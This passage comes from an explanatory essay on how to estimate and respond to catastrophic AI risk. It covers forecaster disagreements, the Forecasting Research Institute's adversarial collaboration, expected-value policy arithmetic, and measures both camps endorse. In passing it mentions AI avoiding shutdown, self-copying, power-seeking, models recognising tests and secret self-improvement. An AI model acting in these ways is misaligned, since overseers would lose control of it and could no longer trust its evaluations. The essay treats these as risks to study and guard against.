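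They suspect many people exaggerate the risk. Those who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also carries an unlimited penalty for giving a zero chance to something that then happens, which encourages high estimates for rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk too. They leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That rule may be fair in a political argument, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

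They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they support forecasts of AI milestones. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that estimates for rare and distant events can be useful for policy as well.

The critique seems right about precision. Nobody can show that 3% is a better estimate than 0.4%, and a politician who quotes either as a scientific finding is misleading people. But a poorly supported estimate could be too low as easily as too high.

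Another problem, raised in a reader's comment under the essay, is that nobody knows what the estimates assume about how people will respond to the risk. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact without including attempts to deflect it, but a forecast about AI cannot exclude human effort, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A forecaster who expects strong regulation may give a low probability, which somebody else may then use to argue against regulation.

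### Risks that may be zero

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already determined, so the 2% reflected only the astronomers' limited knowledge of that path, and further observations resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty comes mostly from events that have not happened yet, so better measurements will not remove much of it.

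Narayanan and Kapoor group misalignment with the asteroid because the fear of it rests on assumptions that may be false. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that an AI this literal-minded would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If told to get paperclips quickly, for example, it might steal them, and its owner would switch it off.

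The AI Futures Project considers the difference between AI and nuclear war one of degree. It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either and AI might strengthen trust.

A risk is not less urgent just because it is called speculative. A 2% chance of an impact was reason enough to keep watching the asteroid 2024 YR4, and if the chance had risen, governments would have had to prepare before they were certain. The label is more useful for deciding what to do first, since it may be worth spending a great deal of money on observations that can show whether a danger is real.

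CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a way to express this kind of ignorance in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. The term p(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The paper describes a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least one in six and at most four in six. Mathematicians call these lower and upper figures belief and plausibility. An official who had both could check whether a policy made sense across the whole range, which is impossible with a single number.

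### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

The 2022 tournament changed few minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study to find out why. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) summarises the study, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

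For eight weeks in April and May 2023, sceptics and worried participants read, argued online and talked on video calls as they estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
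|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence came mostly from outside the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. They lowered their estimates partly because they expected people to act, so citing the lower estimates as a reason not to act would be circular.

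Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and evidence of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research. Neither group's views depended much on AI's economic effects in the next few years.

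The groups differed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%.

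The disagreement reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and no experiment on a current model can show which applies.

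This creates a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, who call misalignment speculative because research might reveal whether the risk is real, but also expect the two camps' differences to survive any evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's results fit the second claim better, at least for evidence that arrives by 2030. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would shift their views, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023.

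There were few participants, and one group was chosen partly through the effective altruism movement, so the medians do not represent experts in general. The sceptics' comments may be more important than their estimates. Several found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

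### Forecasts of progress that were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI model would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

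A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looks in percentages. But in a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

A forecast from spring 2026 may also prove too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of the year an AI model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours, just short of the forecast with more than seven months left. Experts and superforecasters also expected AI to have a larger effect on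 society than they had expected nine months earlier. Yet the median expert still thought it would take until 2050 for a majority of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence existed.

Superforecasters' past errors about AI weaken one reason for trusting their lower estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if anyone had to use such estimates, the superforecasters' were better, because skilled forecasters had made more accurate predictions than specialists in other fields. But superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, which was one of their main disagreements with the worried group.

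However, people who misjudged AI's capabilities may still be right about the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described the AI of the next few years very accurately but, as he later conceded, was mostly wrong about its effects on society. Someone can raise their forecast of AI's capabilities and still think that people will keep AI under control.

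### An illustrative calculation

Economists usually handle uncertainty by multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability. As an invented example, suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that a policy costs 0.5 units and cuts the risk by a fifth. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the policy prevents an expected loss of 2 units, a net gain of 1.5. If it is 0.1%, the policy prevents an expected loss of 0.02 units, so it costs 0.48 more than it saves. The policy breaks even at a probability of 2.5%.

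If there is a 30% chance that the policy instead raises the risk by a fifth, it cuts the risk by only 8% on average, and the break-even probability rises to 6.25%.

| Chance of catastrophe without the policy | Net gain if the policy works | Net gain with a 30% chance that it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.48 | −0.49 |
| 2.5% | 0 | −0.30 |
| 6.25% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 1.1 |

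Two people who both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree about a pause, because one expects it to help and the other thinks it might push the work to less careful developers. If a pause were as likely to backfire as to work, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. If it were more likely to backfire, which is roughly Belrose's position, the people most afraid of AI would have the strongest reason to oppose it.

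The size of the loss doesn't settle whether a restriction is justified either. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness justifies believing in God. If the loss is infinite, even a tiny risk seems to justify any policy that reduces it. But an infinite loss would also magnify the harm of a policy that raised the risk instead.

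Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI because nobody can reliably estimate the numbers it needs, including the benefits lost to legal restrictions. The same doubt applies to their own claim in 2024 that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could know that if the risk itself was so uncertain. They have arguments for the claim, such as the danger of relying on a few companies' models, but no reference class or tested model for it.

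The calculation still helps to check whether an argument is consistent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and supports an expensive pause must either value the future very highly or expect other benefits. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, a policy that cut it by a fifth would be worth up to 0.024 units, about a twentieth of the imaginary policy's cost. Even the sceptics should therefore support cheap measures that work.

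### Freedom and reasonable disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to many restrictions even if the calculation favoured them, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government has to explain its coercion to the people it affects, and it cannot do so with a forecaster's hunch. The explanation matters most when a restriction burdens some people more than others. A ban on open-weight models, for example, would force the people and companies who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger.

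Narayanan and Kapoor think this principle helps explain the fight over California's SB 1047. Some opponents were companies protecting their profits, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars and advocates who opposed the bill did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority. The bill's justification had convinced only people who already shared its premises.

The AI Futures Project doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle evenly. They want governments to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as discrimination and what the state should do about it. A rule that excluded every controversial belief would leave governments very little to do. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that inequality and job losses followed earlier technologies, so people can worry about them without accepting a new theory.

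People who fear AI can also apply the principle to AI companies. A company that trains a dangerous model exposes everyone to a risk that many have good reason to refuse. The law often stops people from endangering others before everyone agrees how large the danger is. Someone who takes the principle strictly can reply that it limits only the state, but that reply offers little to anyone the company harms.

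The principle is strongest against measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming, such as a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI research. It is much weaker against a rule that people can accept for different reasons. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, people can support a law requiring AI companies to isolate dangerous tests from the internet without believing that superintelligence is coming. The sceptical forecasters' comments suggest that people might also agree that a risk is too high without agreeing on its probability, though they could still reject a particular remedy.

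### How long to wait for evidence

A government that does nothing until the evidence improves is also taking a risk. The AI Futures Project compares the dispute with the early days of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of people who thought differently about the virus. One group saw how fast cases were growing and expected a pandemic. The other noted that most frightening forecasts turn out wrong, and that nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well in other countries as in China. Cowen did not know which group was right, though he was becoming more worried.

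The AI Futures Project concludes from Covid-19 that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were sure it was absent. It admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and it asks governments to use their best judgement, not to believe every warning. The comparison makes the case for worrying about AI look somewhat stronger than it is. By March 2020 the virus was already killing people and doctors had centuries of experience with epidemics, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI cause comparable harm.

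The earlier example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose the true risk is either 20% or zero, with equal probability, and the policy is certain to work. Adopting it now brings an expected gain of 1.5 units. If the government could first learn the true risk without losing anything by waiting, it would adopt the policy only if needed, and the expected gain would rise to 1.75 units. But if waiting weakened the policy so that it cut the risk by less than 17.5 percentage points instead of 20, acting at once would be better.

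If there were only a 1% chance that the danger was real, the government should wait, because adopting the policy now would lose 0.46 units on average. Waiting for evidence is therefore sensible only for people who already think the danger is improbable.

The case for acting early is stronger when the harm is irreversible, as extinction would be, because a legislature can later repeal a law that turns out to be unnecessary. But some restrictions might become permanent, as Barnett feared, and a cure they delay would come too late for people who have already died. The argument is strongest for rules that expire unless legislators renew them, and for irreversible decisions such as releasing an open-weight model.

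The evidence may also never come, because much of it is inside the companies, which have little reason to publish results that would invite regulation. A government that demands proof before it acts but does not require companies to share what they know may wait indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that evidence will not appear on its own. They want governments to monitor how people use AI and where it fails, and to fund joint work by researchers who disagree.

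### Measures both sides have endorsed

Some of those researchers have already worked together. In July 2025 CSET held a workshop at which Kapoor and a member of the *AI 2027* team looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then brought Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published that November.

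They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such a system within a decade, nothing would be normal about it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very unlikely, but concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

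On policy, all of them supported the following measures:

- Developers of frontier models must disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors test models regularly during training and again at the end.
- The law gives whistleblowers stronger protection and shields independent safety researchers from legal action.
- Information about safety incidents and new capabilities reaches the public quickly.
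- Governments hire enough technical experts to follow what the companies are doing.

None of these measures requires agreement about the probability of extinction. They cost little compared with a pause, are unlikely to make a catastrophe more probable, and would produce some of the evidence that both sides lack. They could still fail if companies publish vague reports or if auditors cannot test models properly, which is already a concern because some models recognise when they are being tested.

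Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that governments should concentrate on how people use AI, but in agreeing to auditing they accept outside checks before a model is finished. All the authors also thought it would be dangerous, and possibly catastrophic, if AI began to improve rapidly in secret. They wanted governments to watch for this, which would require a regulator to look inside AI companies.

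They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They did not say what law, if any, should enforce this, and they did not endorse licences, a pause or a power to stop training.

They were still working together on ways to tell early which of the two futures they predicted was arriving. If they succeed, governments could agree in advance which results would trigger stricter rules and which would lift them. People who disagree about the odds could support such a law, since each side would expect the results to prove it right.
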